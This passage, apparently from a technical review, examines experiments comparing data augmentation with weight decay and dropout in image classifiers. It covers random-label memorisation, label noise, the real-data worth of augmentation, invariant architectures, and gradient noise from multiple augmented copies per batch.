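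Hernández-García and König attribute these drops to regularisation strengths chosen for other conditions. In a preliminary study, *Further advantages of data augmentation on convolutional neural networks* (2018), they concede that retuning these strengths might help the regularised networks but would take considerable time and effort. The experiments therefore show that augmentation settings carry over to new conditions more easily, which is a practical advantage, but they do not show how well weight decay and dropout would perform if retuned.

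### What the comparison leaves out

Keeping the original settings also put the unregularised networks at a disadvantage. In an earlier paper, *Do Deep Nets Really Need Weight Decay and Dropout?* (2018), Hernández-García and König mention that networks with neither regularisation nor augmentation did better at a higher learning rate. These networks could therefore have been stronger, and all the gains measured against them are probably somewhat too large. On the other hand, augmentation alone did about as well as augmentation with weight decay and dropout, even though the settings were chosen for the combination.

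Hernández-García and König averaged each network's predictions over ten randomly shifted and flipped copies of every test image, because this gave slightly better test accuracy. They did this even for networks trained without augmentation. Averaging could have helped those networks by making their predictions less dependent on position, or hurt them by using unfamiliar images, so the difference between light augmentation and none might be larger or smaller with ordinary testing on the original images.

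The supplement reports test accuracies and the size of the weights, but no training accuracy or training loss, so the study supports only the claim about test error, not the one about training error. Training accuracy would have been especially useful for the 15-layer network on CIFAR-10. With weight decay and dropout on, light augmentation lowered its test accuracy from 86.26% to 85.04%, which might mean that the network could no longer fit its training images.

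*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, reports both training and held-out accuracy for a small example in which a network learned to tell plus signs from circles using only 12 training images. Held-out accuracy was 72.7% with neither technique, 84.0% with weight decay, and 95.3% with 20 altered copies of each training image. Training accuracy was 100% in all three cases. Both techniques therefore improved held-out accuracy without raising training accuracy, but the example used a toy problem and only one strength of weight decay, so it is weak evidence about which technique works better.

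### Comparisons with retuned weight decay

Studies that tune weight decay to the network and the data find that it can add much to the benefit of augmentation. Brigato and Mougiakakou trained wide residual networks on 1% of CIFAR-10 (50 images per class), with only flips and four-pixel shifts as augmentation. They tried up to 100 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for each of several networks.

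For a 16-layer network with a learning rate of 0.18, raising weight decay from 0.00005 to 0.0083 increased test accuracy from 54.1% to 65.2%. The next value tested, 0.023, reduced accuracy to 33.2%, and any higher value reduced it to chance. An experimenter who took a value from elsewhere could easily conclude that weight decay was useless or harmful. Suitable values vary widely between datasets. *Image Classification with Small Datasets* (2022) lists tuned values from 0.00041 to 0.018, a factor of 44.

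Brigato and Mougiakakou chose their settings only from networks that fitted all 500 training images. Among these, the networks whose weights were smallest after the first 50 corrections generally had the lowest test loss, and a higher product of learning rate and weight decay tended to make the weights small. Weight decay can therefore lower test error when training error is already zero, as augmentation is claimed to do.

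Their best network was wider, trained for longer and reached 66.5%. A narrower network trained with Mixup reached about the same accuracy, 66.16%, so tuning, size and training time together made up for weaker augmentation. With the same amount of data, Hernández-García and König's lightly augmented networks reached about 44% without weight decay or dropout, and less with them. Part of the difference may be that their networks were trained too little. If they kept the original batch size of 128 and 350 passes over the data, All-CNN received about 1,400 weight updates, compared with 25,000 to 75,000 in the later study.

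Larger datasets show the same need for retuning. In *Revisiting ResNets*, Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet with a weight decay of either 0.0001 or 0.00004. They added RandAugment, which applies a random sequence of image alterations, and label smoothing, which makes the training labels slightly less certain.

| ResNet-50 trained with | Weight decay 0.0001 | Weight decay 0.00004 |
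|---|---|---|
| No added techniques | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| RandAugment and label smoothing | 82.4% | 82.3% |
| RandAugment, label smoothing and dropout | 82.2% | 82.7% |

The best weight decay value falls as other techniques are added, and dropout helps only at the lower value. In a separate series on the deeper ResNet-200, adding dropout after RandAugment lowered accuracy from 81.0% to 80.7%, and reducing weight decay then raised it to 82.2%. These differences are averages of only two runs. Bello and colleagues did not try removing weight decay altogether, so the results show that less weight decay is needed alongside augmentation, but not how much accuracy a network would lose without it.

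The two groups also disagree about what augmentation does to the weights. Bello and colleagues cite evidence that it makes them smaller, which would make weight decay partly redundant. Hernández-García and König found the opposite in most of their networks. In the wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10 without weight decay or dropout, the weight norm was 139.0 with no augmentation, 153.6 with light augmentation and 170.4 with heavier augmentation. Since batch normalisation cancels much of the effect of weight scale, these norms are weak evidence of how simple the learned functions are.

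Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, have fewer assumptions about images built into their design than convolutional networks. Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *How to train your ViT?*, compared 28 combinations of settings for them: seven levels of augmentation using Mixup and RandAugment, two values of weight decay, and either no dropout or dropout together with stochastic depth, which randomly skips whole layers.

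Under the heading "Prefer augmentation to regularization", Steiner and colleagues report that almost every kind of augmentation or regularisation helped on ImageNet. On ImageNet-21k, about ten times larger, almost everything hurt when total computation stayed the same, except in the largest models. With ten times more training, augmentation helped more of the models, but dropout and stochastic depth still almost always hurt.

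Steiner and colleagues' results agree with Hernández-García and König's on dropout, but provide little evidence about weight decay, which was used in all 28 settings. Even the models without added augmentation were trained with random crops and flips, so the comparison measures the effect of stronger augmentation, not of augmentation as a whole. Steiner and colleagues also tested only one strength of dropout.

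*On What We Can Learn from Low-Resolution Data* (2026) varied weight decay more thoroughly, trying 12 values from 0.001 to 2.5 with five runs each on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the data in high resolution. Without the low-resolution data, neither a vision transformer nor a convolutional network matched the best result obtained with it, at any weight decay. A penalty on the weights could not replace the information in more images. This supports the case for augmentation only by analogy, because the study tested added low-resolution data, not augmentation. The transformer was much more sensitive to weight decay than the convolutional network and did best at about 0.05, which is another reason to tune the penalty separately for each architecture before comparing it with other methods.

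## Augmentation when the training labels are random

Experiments show that networks trained with augmentation can still fit random labels, though this takes much longer, and that along the way they learn features useful for recognising the true classes. A network can fit random labels only by memorising, so this result counts against one simple explanation of why augmentation works. In that explanation, a network that gets a fresh alteration of each image at every pass can no longer memorise individual images, so it has to learn patterns that carry over to new ones. The explanation also conflicts with Hernández-García and König's claim that augmentation leaves effective capacity unchanged.

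### Fitting random labels with augmentation on

Zhang and colleagues ran most of their random-label experiments without augmentation, but in an appendix they report adding it when training the small Inception model on CIFAR-10. Each image kept the same random label, while its augmentation changed on every pass through the training set. Inception reached 99.93% training accuracy with random cropping, and 99.28% with mirror flips and rotations of up to 25 degrees.

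These accuracies are for altered copies of the training images. Random cropping has few possible outcomes, so the network could already have been trained on every crop. Rotation by a random angle almost never produces the same picture twice, so to give a newly rotated image its random label, the network must have treated it like earlier copies of the same image. The accuracy with rotation therefore shows that the network learned some invariance while memorising.

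Fitting the random labels with augmentation took more passes over the data and a change in a decay factor, evidently the one that shrinks the learning rate after each pass, from 0.95 to 0.999. After 100 passes, the learning rate falls to 0.6% of its starting value with a factor of 0.95, but only to about 90% with 0.999. Whether augmentation reduces effective capacity therefore depends on how long training lasts. With augmentation, Inception could still fit 50,000 random labels given enough time, as Hernández-García and König would expect, but in a fixed number of passes it could probably fit fewer than it could without augmentation.

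### Testing the features with the true labels

Zhang and colleagues measured only how well the network fitted the random labels. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022), Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues also examined what a network learns about images while fitting random labels.

Anagnostidis and colleagues split each network into an encoder and a projector. The encoder was a standard convolutional network, ResNet18 or VGG11, without its final layers. It converted an image into a list of numbers, the image's features. The projector, a network with one hidden layer, converted the features into scores for the classes. The researchers gave each training image a fixed random label and trained both parts together, without weight decay or dropout.

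The augmentation was strong. It combined mirror flips, colour changes, occasional conversion to greyscale, and crops that could keep as little as 8% of the image. It also included Mixup, which blended the random labels along with the images.

After training, Anagnostidis and colleagues removed the projector and tested the encoder's features. They predicted the class of each test image from the true labels of the 20 training images with the most similar features. The random-label networks were trained without these true labels. The table gives the accuracy on test images.

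| Network and dataset | Untrained | Random labels | Random labels + augmentation | True labels | True labels + augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 40.6% | 12.4% | 76.2% | 83.6% | 91.3% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 44.3% | 15.0% | 71.9% | 83.0% | 89.0% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 16.6% | 5.0% | 42.7% | 50.5% | 68.2% |
| ResNet18, TinyImageNet | 4.6% | 2.4% | 33.4% | 38.3% | 46.6% |

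All the trained networks, with or without augmentation, had zero training error on the unaltered images. Yet when the labels were random, augmentation raised the accuracy of ResNet18's features on CIFAR-10 from 12.4% to 76.2%.

The untrained network does better than the 10% expected from guessing because even random filters give similar features to similar images. When a network fits the random labels perfectly, Anagnostidis and colleagues call the memorisation benign if its features give higher accuracy than they did before training, and malign if they do not. On CIFAR-10, memorisation was malign without augmentation and benign with it.

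The nearest-neighbour test somewhat overstates the damage done by training on random labels without augmentation. When Anagnostidis and colleagues trained a linear classifier on ResNet18's CIFAR-10 features, accuracy was 29.8% after random-label training without augmentation, 43.8% for the untrained network and 77.0% after random-label training with augmentation. The ranking is the same as in the nearest-neighbour test, but the features learned without augmentation still held some information about the true classes.

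Random labels contain no information about what the images show, so the improvement must come from the images and the choice of alterations. Self-supervised learning, which doesn't use labels, often relies on both as well, by training a network to produce similar features for two altered copies of an image.

### Slow training and a split between layers

Fitting random labels took far longer with augmentation than without it. For about 3,000 passes, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the features improved, and then both began to improve rapidly. Most training runs would have ended long before that, and an experimenter who stopped after a few hundred passes would have concluded that augmentation prevents memorisation.

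Anagnostidis and colleagues also applied the nearest-neighbour test to each layer, once with the true labels and once with the random ones. In the encoder, the features predicted the true classes better than before training but predicted the random labels no better than guessing. Only the projector, which forms the network's last layers, had memorised the random labels. Its features predicted them better than guessing, while accuracy on the true classes fell sharply, to roughly the level of guessing.

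Augmentation improved the encoder's features but not the complete network's predictions. Those predictions come from the projector, which outputs random labels, so the network's test error on the true classes stays near 90%. The 76.2% is the accuracy of a different classifier, which uses the encoder's features and 50,000 true labels.

Other experiments have also found that networks can keep useful features after memorising wrong labels. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) examines whether the internal features of networks trained on corrupted labels can still support good predictions on test data. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) reports that they can, even as the network's own predictions get worse late in training. It also cites earlier evidence that memorisation occurs in the later layers.

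### The capacity explanation

Anagnostidis and colleagues explain benign memorisation by a limit on how much a network can memorise in a given time. They define the capacity Cₜ as the largest number of examples for which training can fit every possible labelling within t steps. CIFAR-10's 50,000 images are within this limit for a ResNet18, but B altered copies of each image make 50,000 × B examples, which exceeds the limit when B is large enough. The network then can't memorise each copy separately. It can still fit the labels by giving all copies of an image similar features, leaving about 50,000 things to memorise.

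In one experiment, every image had B fixed copies, each with its own random label. As B grew, ResNet18 became unable to fit the labels within 980,000 steps. In a parallel experiment, all copies of an image shared one random label. The features then improved as B grew, eventually became better than the untrained network's, and levelled off.

The number of steps was the same for every B, so the network saw each copy less often as B grew. It saw each copy about 5,000 times with one copy per image and 50 times with 100. Its failure to fit the labels shows a limit on what training can achieve in that number of steps, and the network might have fit more of them with more steps.

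The size of the projector is harder to reconcile with the capacity explanation. A larger projector can presumably memorise more, which should leave less need for useful features. The network could not learn at all below a certain width, but above it wider projectors generally gave better features. The projector's standard size was 65,536. If this is the number of hidden units, the projector has about 34 million weights, roughly three times as many as the ResNet18 encoder. A fresh alteration at every pass makes the number of copies practically unlimited, so they might exceed even this projector's capacity. That would still not explain why wider projectors give better features.

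### Independent images in place of altered copies

Anagnostidis and colleagues used a thought experiment to show that it is not enough for alterations to preserve the true class. Suppose an ideal alteration could turn a picture of a cat into a completely different picture of a cat. This would be as good as collecting more data if the labels were true. But if the labels were random, one cat might be labelled "giraffe" and another "truck", and the alteration would produce many unrelated cats under each label. The network would have to memorise each one, because nothing in the pictures would indicate which cats shared a label.

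The experiment used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 50 real images of the same true class as the "copies" of each. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet18's features.

| Training data | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 images, no augmentation | 36.75% | 11.41% |
| 1,000 images, 50 independent images for each | 82.73% | 12.41% |
| 1,000 images, ordinary augmentation | 69.7% | 54.7% |

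With true labels, independent images were 13 points better than ordinary augmentation, but with random labels they gave almost no benefit and brought malign memorisation back. The copies made by ordinary augmentation resemble one another, so a network can group them without knowing what they depict.

This result is a fairly weak test of the capacity explanation. ResNet18 can memorise 50,000 independent images, so the explanation predicts malign memorisation whether or not the copies resemble one another. A stronger test would need more independent images than the network can memorise.

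Anagnostidis and colleagues conclude that augmentation plays a very different role when the labels are random, so the experiment is limited evidence about ordinary training. Augmentation can cause a model to learn to group altered copies, but its usual benefit with true labels may have other sources as well.

### Why random labels still favour invariance

A short calculation shows how augmentation can teach a network something even when the labels are meaningless. Take one image with B altered copies, let f₁, …, f_B be the network's outputs for them and f̄ the average output, and let y be the label. For squared error, Anagnostidis and colleagues prove that

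(1/B) Σₐ ‖fₐ − y‖² = (1/2B²) Σₐ Σ_b ‖fₐ − f_b‖² + ‖f̄ − y‖²

The left side is the image's augmented training loss. The first term on the right measures how much the outputs for different copies disagree, and it does not contain the label. Suppose the label is 1 and the outputs for two copies are 0.2 and 0.6. The squared errors are 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40. The average output is 0.4, so the last term is 0.36 and the first term is the remaining 0.04. Training reduces the first term by making the outputs agree, whether the label is right or wrong.

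The equation concerns the final output, so it does not explain why the encoder becomes invariant. Anagnostidis and colleagues think this happens because the encoder's convolutional design makes invariance easier to learn there than in the projector. They measured invariance by dividing the average distance between the features of two copies of an image by the average distance between the features of different images. A lower ratio means more invariance.

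| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | Ratio | Accuracy of features |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.867 | 40.6% |
| Random labels | 0.989 | 12.4% |
| Random labels + augmentation | 0.680 | 76.2% |
| True labels | 0.912 | 83.6% |
| True labels + augmentation | 0.691 | 91.3% |

Augmentation made the features more invariant with both true and random labels, but accuracy depends on more than invariance. Without augmentation, training on true labels made the features slightly less invariant than the untrained network's but doubled their accuracy. With augmentation, random labels gave about the same invariance as true labels, but accuracy was 15 points lower.

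### When only some labels are wrong

Real datasets usually have some wrong labels among mostly correct ones. Since a network can learn the true classes while memorising the errors, augmentation might help with either. Pereira, Carneiro and Cordeiro (2022), in *A Study on the Impact of Data Augmentation*, trained a ResNet-18 for 200 passes on CIFAR-10 with part of the labels randomly changed. They report the best test accuracy during training as well as the final one. These are the results at a noise rate of 50%:

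| Augmentation | Best test accuracy | Final test accuracy | Decline (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.96% | 39.67% | 23.29 |
| Random cropping | 76.04% | 54.94% | 21.10 |
| AutoAugment | 67.87% | 42.31% | 25.56 |
| AutoAugment and cropping | 78.84% | 75.88% | 2.96 |

The decline probably happens because the network gradually memorises wrong labels. Cropping alone raised the final accuracy by 15 points but hardly changed the decline, so most of its benefit came from better learning before the decline began. AutoAugment and cropping together raised the final accuracy by 36 points, about 16 from a higher peak and 20 from a smaller decline. The smaller decline could be due to less memorisation.

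Pereira and colleagues do not report how many wrong labels the networks had fitted, so the combination may only have delayed memorisation beyond 200 passes. The long delay that Anagnostidis and colleagues observed makes this plausible. The best accuracies also slightly overstate performance, as do Zhang and colleagues' figures for early stopping.

Adding more augmentation sometimes lowered accuracy. At a noise rate of 80%, AutoAugment and cropping raised the final accuracy from 18.25% to 56.76%, but using all 13 basic alterations together reduced it to 10%, no better than guessing. The gain was much smaller on Clothing1M, a set of a million shop photographs with naturally occurring label errors. There, combining cropping, AutoAugment and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, raised accuracy from 70.30% to 71.85%.

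Memorising wrong labels does not always raise test error. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs using 2,800 images of each, plus 1,400 images of cars randomly labelled as cats or dogs. Small or shallow networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorised the cars' labels. Large, deep convolutional networks reached their best test error after fitting every random label, and then hardly deteriorated. The main runs used no augmentation, but runs with augmentation and other standard training techniques showed the same pattern. So did runs with randomly labelled cats and dogs in place of the cars. For such networks, augmentation would not have to prevent memorisation to lower test error.

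### Augmentation in methods that look for wrong labels

Some training methods try to identify the wrong labels. Networks usually fit correct labels first, so a high loss early in training suggests that the label is wrong. In *Augmentation Strategies for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Nishi, Ding and colleagues (2021) tested augmentation in DivideMix, which trains two networks and treats examples with suspicious labels as unlabelled.

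Crops and flips raised DivideMix's best test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.94% to 96.10% with 20% of the labels wrong, and from 27.58% to 76.00% with 90% wrong. Nishi and colleagues then reached 91.88% at the higher noise level by using weakly augmented images to decide which labels to trust and images augmented with AutoAugment to update the weights.

At 90% noise, using AutoAugment from the start rather than later reduced the best accuracy from 91.9% to 35.3%, and the final accuracy was 10%. The strong alterations raised the loss on correctly labelled images, so the loss no longer distinguished them well from mislabelled ones. At noise levels of 20% and 50%, an early start did no harm. Much of augmentation's effect here depends on how DivideMix sorts its examples. In ordinary training with 20% wrong labels, AutoAugment helped less, raising the best accuracy from 86.8% to 89.9% and the final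 accuracy from 82.7% to 85.1%.

Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise*, argue on theoretical grounds that augmentation makes learning less tolerant of wrong labels. They derive an upper limit on the noise rate at which the training loss is guaranteed to stay within a chosen distance ε of the best loss possible with correct labels. Without augmentation, the limit is ε/(σΔ_y), where Δ_y measures how far the wrong labels are from the true ones and σ measures how sensitive the loss is to changes. With augmentation, it is (ε − σΔ_x)/(σΔ_y), which is always lower because Δ_x, the average distance between an image and its altered copy, is positive.

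A weaker guarantee does not mean that the network performs worse, however. In the formula, any change to an image weakens the guarantee, even a harmless shift of a few pixels, and the benefit of invariance is left out. The formula also assumes a convex loss, and Zheng and Teng warn that the proofs may contain minor errors. They say that augmentation lowered performance in most of Pereira and colleagues' experiments. But at 50% noise on CIFAR-10, only two of the 30 augmentation settings tested with ordinary training had a lower final accuracy than no augmentation. Their claim has more support on MNIST, where ten of 27 settings did worse than no augmentation at the same noise level, although none of those ten included random cropping.

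### Measuring memorisation during ordinary training

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) measured memorisation in networks trained on true labels. Each training image was given an additional random label, and a small extra layer learned to predict it from the network's features. Learning these labels did not change the rest of the network. If the extra layer succeeds, the features must contain enough detail to tell individual training images apart. This is a broader meaning of memorisation than usual, since such details could also be useful for new images.

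In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet with only flips as augmentation, the extra layer correctly predicted about 70% of the random labels, which had 100,000 possible values. Mixup lowered accuracy on the random labels in a wide residual network on CIFAR-100, but the network still memorised substantially even at the strongest setting. This agrees with the random-label experiments, in which augmentation changed how networks memorised but did not stop them.

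Becker and colleagues also added a penalty that discouraged the network from producing features that revealed the random labels. The penalty nearly eliminated this kind of memorisation on both datasets. On ImageNet, test accuracy rose by 1.5 points to 68.5% while training accuracy fell. On CIFAR-100, training accuracy stayed the same and test accuracy fell. Near-duplicates across CIFAR-100's training and test sets explain part of this drop, because memorising a training image helps the network classify its near-duplicate in the test set.

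Becker and colleagues suggest that memorisation is useful when a dataset has too few examples of some kinds of image, because a new image may resemble one training image more than it fits any general pattern. Two further experiments support this. On smaller subsets of ImageNet, the penalty no longer helped, even though the networks memorised more. On a version of ImageNet with very unequal class sizes, a network trained with the penalty failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. So even where augmentation reduces memorisation, that alone need not lower test error.

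## Experiments that separate extra data, invariance and gradient noise

Augmentation can lower test error in networks that still memorise, so less memorisation cannot be the whole explanation. The altered copies may act as extra data, and may also teach the network an invariance that holds for new images. Choosing the alterations at random also makes training noisier, which may lead to weights that generalise better. In *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) tested all three explanations.

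### How many images augmentation is worth

Geiping and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but several times as many images. After they removed duplicates and all the CIFAR-10 images, 193,523 training images remained, so they could compare an augmented network trained on 48,000 images with unaugmented networks trained on up to 192,000. They trained every network with weight decay for 60,000 weight updates, so those with more data did not train for longer.

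The comparison gives an exchange rate between augmentation and real images. Let x be the number of real training images, f_ref(x) the test accuracy of a network trained on them without augmentation, and f_aug(x) the accuracy with augmentation. The inverse function f_ref⁻¹ takes an accuracy and returns the number of images that an unaugmented network needs to reach it. The number of extra images that the augmentation is worth is then

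f_ref⁻¹( f_aug(x) ) − x

Geiping and colleagues fitted a curve of the form f(x) = ax^(−c) + b to the measured accuracies, where x is the number of training images. Because a is negative, accuracy rises with x towards the limit b, at a rate set by c. If the curve for an unaugmented network were f_ref(x) = 1 − 40/√x, for example, the network would classify 80% of test images correctly after training on 40,000 images and 90% after training on 160,000. Augmentation that raised the accuracy at 40,000 images to 90% would therefore improve accuracy as much as 160,000 − 40,000 = 120,000 extra images.

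TrivialAugment applies one alteration drawn at random from a list of 14. With 50,000 real images, using it on top of flips and crops helped about as much as 100,000 extra real images. Its benefit shrank quickly on larger training sets. Mirror flips alone helped less at 50,000 images but kept helping up to about 350,000, a figure that is extrapolated because CINIC-10 is not that large.

### Consistency and diversity

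Geiping and colleagues explain this difference by consistency and diversity, two properties that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues had earlier devised ways to measure. An augmentation is consistent if its copies look as if they came from the same source as the real images. It is diverse if it produces many usefully different copies.

To separate the two, they replaced each of 48,000 images with a fixed number of altered copies, made once before training. The table gives each result as a multiple of the original dataset's size, so 2 means that the network did as well as one trained on 96,000 unaugmented images.

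| Alteration | 1 fixed copy | 4 fixed copies | 16 fixed copies | Fresh copy at each pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror flips | 0.99 | 1.79 | 1.85 | 1.88 |
| Flips and crops | 0.99 | 2.94 | about 4 | 3.79 |
| TrivialAugment, flips and crops | 0.70 | 1.98 | 3.71 | about 4 |
| Upside-down flips | 0.68 | 1.09 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| Blur | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

One copy per image adds no variety, so the first column mainly measures consistency. Replacing half the images with their reflections barely reduced the dataset's worth, while TrivialAugment's distortions reduced it by 30%. When every image was upside down, the 48,000 images were worth only about 2,400 unaltered ones, since the test images are upright. Consistency also depends on what the images show. On EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, random mirroring made 48,000 images worth fewer than 8,000 unaltered ones.

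The gain from adding more augmented copies of each image measures the diversity of the augmentation. Mirror flips soon stop adding new images, because each picture has only two versions. TrivialAugment starts from a lower value but is still improving at 16 copies. Its variety outweighs its distortion when the training set is small, but the distortion hurts when the set is large, because the real images already supply most of the variety.

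The estimates are rough at the top end. In the table, TrivialAugment is worth about 144,000 extra images when the training set has 48,000, whereas the fitted curves give about 100,000 at 50,000. A multiple of 4 is the largest that could be measured directly with the unaugmented networks, and Geiping and colleagues mark the values of 4 as extrapolated.

An exchange rate measures how much real data would give the same accuracy, but it doesn't show that augmentation works in the same way as real data. Tests on other images suggest that it sometimes does not. Blur lowered accuracy on CINIC-10, but on CIFAR-10, whose makers processed the images slightly differently, it gave the accuracy expected from 1.40 times as much data. On CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with artificial blur, noise and other damage, blur raised accuracy above the ceiling b of the unaugmented curve. The exchange rate is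 then undefined, because by this estimate no number of additional clean images would give the same accuracy. Mirror flips, which were very useful on CINIC-10, lowered accuracy on the damaged images to the level expected from 0.63 times as much data.

### Networks built to ignore mirroring

If invariance fully explained the benefit of augmentation, a network that is invariant by design should do just as well without it. Geiping and colleagues tested this for mirroring with three versions of ResNet-18. The first averaged its predictions for each image and its reflection. The second used a fixed rule to choose between the image and its reflection, so the network received the same input for both. The third had filters constrained to treat left and right alike. All three had the same number of basic weights.

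Without augmentation, the invariant networks did better than the ordinary one, so invariance itself helps. But on small and medium-sized training sets, the ordinary network trained with random flips did better still, even though nothing forces it to be exactly invariant. The invariant networks caught up only on large training sets.

The designs themselves could partly explain the shortfall. Constrained filters limit which features a network can learn, and a rule for choosing an orientation may give a different result after a tiny change to the image. However, three such different designs are less likely to have all fallen short for unrelated reasons. Mirroring is a very simple invariance, with only one altered version per image, so the experiment provides little evidence of how an architecture invariant to crops or colour changes would compare.

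### Crops that resemble no test image

In another experiment, Geiping and colleagues took one CIFAR-10 picture from each of the ten classes and rotated each picture by many angles. The task was to identify which of the ten pictures had been rotated. They used some angles for training and others for testing, and augmented the training images with mirror flips or random crops. Rotation never mirrors or crops a picture, so these augmentations could not produce a possible test image.

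Flips and crops both improved test accuracy, but crops, which produce many more versions, helped far more. Crops also helped in a harder test, where the network had to classify rotations of CIFAR-10 pictures that it had not trained on. An alteration can therefore be useful even if new images never vary in that way.

Invariance could still be the reason. A slight rotation moves each part of a picture by a few pixels or less, much as a crop does, so a network that learns to tolerate small shifts may also tolerate small rotations. That explanation works less well for mirror flips, but flips also helped less.

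### Measuring noise and flatness

The remaining explanation is gradient noise. The gradient determines the direction and size of each update to the weights, and it varies slightly between batches because each batch contains different images. Randomly altering the images adds more variation. Many researchers believe that noisy gradients lead training towards flat solutions, where the weights can move some distance before the loss rises, and that flat solutions generalise better.

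Geiping and colleagues paused training every ten passes and computed the gradients of many random batches. They measured gradient noise as the typical distance between one batch's gradient and the average gradient. To measure flatness, they moved the finished network's weights in random directions until the loss on unaltered images reached 1.0, and recorded the average distance, with larger distances meaning flatter solutions. They scaled both measures to the size of the network's filters.

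They also varied how training used the altered copies. The copies were either fresh at each pass or drawn from a fixed set of four per image. Several copies of an image could go into the same batch, which averages out some of the noise, or the copies could be spread across batches as usual. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the end of training:

| Use of the copies | Flips and crops: noise | Flips and crops: flatness | With TrivialAugment: noise | With TrivialAugment: flatness |
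|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, spread across batches | 24.7 | 16.3 | 31.3 | 20.1 |
| Fresh, same batch | 15.7 | 11.9 | 25.5 | 16.1 |
| Fixed, spread across batches | 13.6 | 10.1 | 22.7 | 16.3 |
| Fixed, same batch | 10.3 | 8.2 | 14.1 | 10.4 |

The network trained without augmentation had a gradient noise of 13.2 and a flatness of 11.4. Early in training, its gradients were noisier than those of the augmented networks, but the noise soon faded, probably because an image the network already fits well produces almost no gradient. New random changes to the images keep the loss on them higher, as He and colleagues found with AutoAugment, so the augmented images continue to produce gradients.

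Noise and flatness rise together in the table, but the difference between fresh and fixed copies is hard to interpret because fixed copies are also less varied. Comparing copies in the same batch with copies spread across batches is a cleaner test of noise, since both arrangements have the same average gradient for a given set of weights.

Flatness tracks the gain in accuracy less closely. With four fixed copies made by flips and crops and spread across batches, the network was slightly less flat than the one without augmentation (10.1 against 11.4). In the exchange-rate experiment, four such copies made the dataset as useful as one almost three times its size. The two experiments used the same kind of network but different datasets. They suggest that augmentation can improve accuracy a lot without making the solution flatter.

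The effect on flatness also varied with the network. For MobileNetV2, a compact network, flatness on CIFAR-100 was 7.79 with fresh flips and crops and 7.78 without augmentation. On CINIC-10, flatness correlated with the number of extra images for most alterations, but not for TrivialAugment. Networks trained with TrivialAugment were fairly flat at every dataset size, and Geiping and colleagues suggest that this flatness may be "artificial" and unconnected to accuracy.

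### Several copies of an image in one batch

*Augment your batch* (Hoffer, Ben-Nun and colleagues, 2019) found that averaging out the noise from random alterations lowered test error. If that noise were an important benefit, averaging it out should have raised test error. The experiment put M altered copies of each image into the batch, making the batch M times larger, and kept the learning rate and the number of passes the same.

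Using 40 copies raised the accuracy of a ResNet-44 on CIFAR-10 from 93.7% to 95.43%. The augmentation included Cutout, which blanks out a random square of the image. On ImageNet, AlexNet improved from 58.25% to 62.31% with eight copies, and ResNet-50 from 76.3% to 76.86% with four. The baselines already used ordinary augmentation, so these gains come only from using more copies at once.

A network trained with several altered copies of each image per batch also processes many more altered images overall. To check whether this explained the improvement, Hoffer and colleagues compared training with ten copies per batch to ordinary large-batch training for ten times as many passes. Both networks processed the same number of altered images, but the one trained with ten copies per batch was still half a percentage point more accurate.

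Hoffer and colleagues explain this through the stability of training. Near a solution, the loss in one direction is roughly ½λw², where w is the distance from the solution and λ is the curvature. A step with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηλ)w. This shrinks w only if λ is below 2/η, so with a learning rate of 0.1, training cannot settle where the curvature exceeds 20. They prove that training in batches is stable if the largest curvature of every batch is below 2/η. Larger batches average out differences between images, which lets training settle in solutions where the curvature varies greatly from image to image. These solutions may generalise worse. Copies of the same image resemble one another, so adding them to a batch should average out less than adding different images.

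The measured gradients support this only weakly. In a partly trained network, the correlation between the gradients of an image and its altered copy was 0.56, compared with 0.42 for two images of the same class. By the end of training these correlations had fallen to 0.13 and 0.04, so an altered copy gave a gradient almost as independent as that of a new image. Fort, Brock and colleagues (2021) point out in *Drawing Multiple Augmentation Samples Per Image During Training Efficiently Decreases Test Error* that the explanation also does not account for large batches with several copies of each image doing better than small batches with one.

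Fort and colleagues ran a more careful version of the experiment. Augmentation changes the average gradient, because training minimises the loss on altered copies instead of originals. It also adds noise to the gradient, because each batch contains only a sample of the possible copies. Averaging the gradient over n copies of each example reduces this noise without changing the average gradient. If the copies are drawn independently, using 16 cuts the noise's standard deviation to a quarter.

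A wide residual network trained on CIFAR-100 with 64 different images per batch reached a test accuracy of 61.4% without augmentation, 74.1% with one augmented copy of each image and 74.3% with 16. The learning rate and training length were tuned separately for each number of copies. Using 16 copies removed most of the gradient noise from augmentation but kept the full gain of nearly 13 points. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 reached 77.9% with one copy and 78.4% with eight, but each setting was run only once.

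More copies also helped when the total batch size stayed the same, so that each batch contained fewer different images. With batches of 1,024 on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 73.7% with four copies of each image and 72.1% with one. Berman, Jégou and colleagues (2019) found a similar gain in *MultiGrain*, where three copies per image raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.2% to 76.8%. They reported that repeated copies did harm in small batches, but they kept the learning rate fixed. Fort and colleagues found a benefit in small batches too when they lowered the learning rate.

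In these experiments, the training loss on the original images fell faster when extra copies enlarged the batch, but more slowly when the batch size stayed fixed, because the batch then contained fewer different images. Test accuracy improved in both cases, so a better fit to the training images cannot be the common cause.

### Whether the findings conflict

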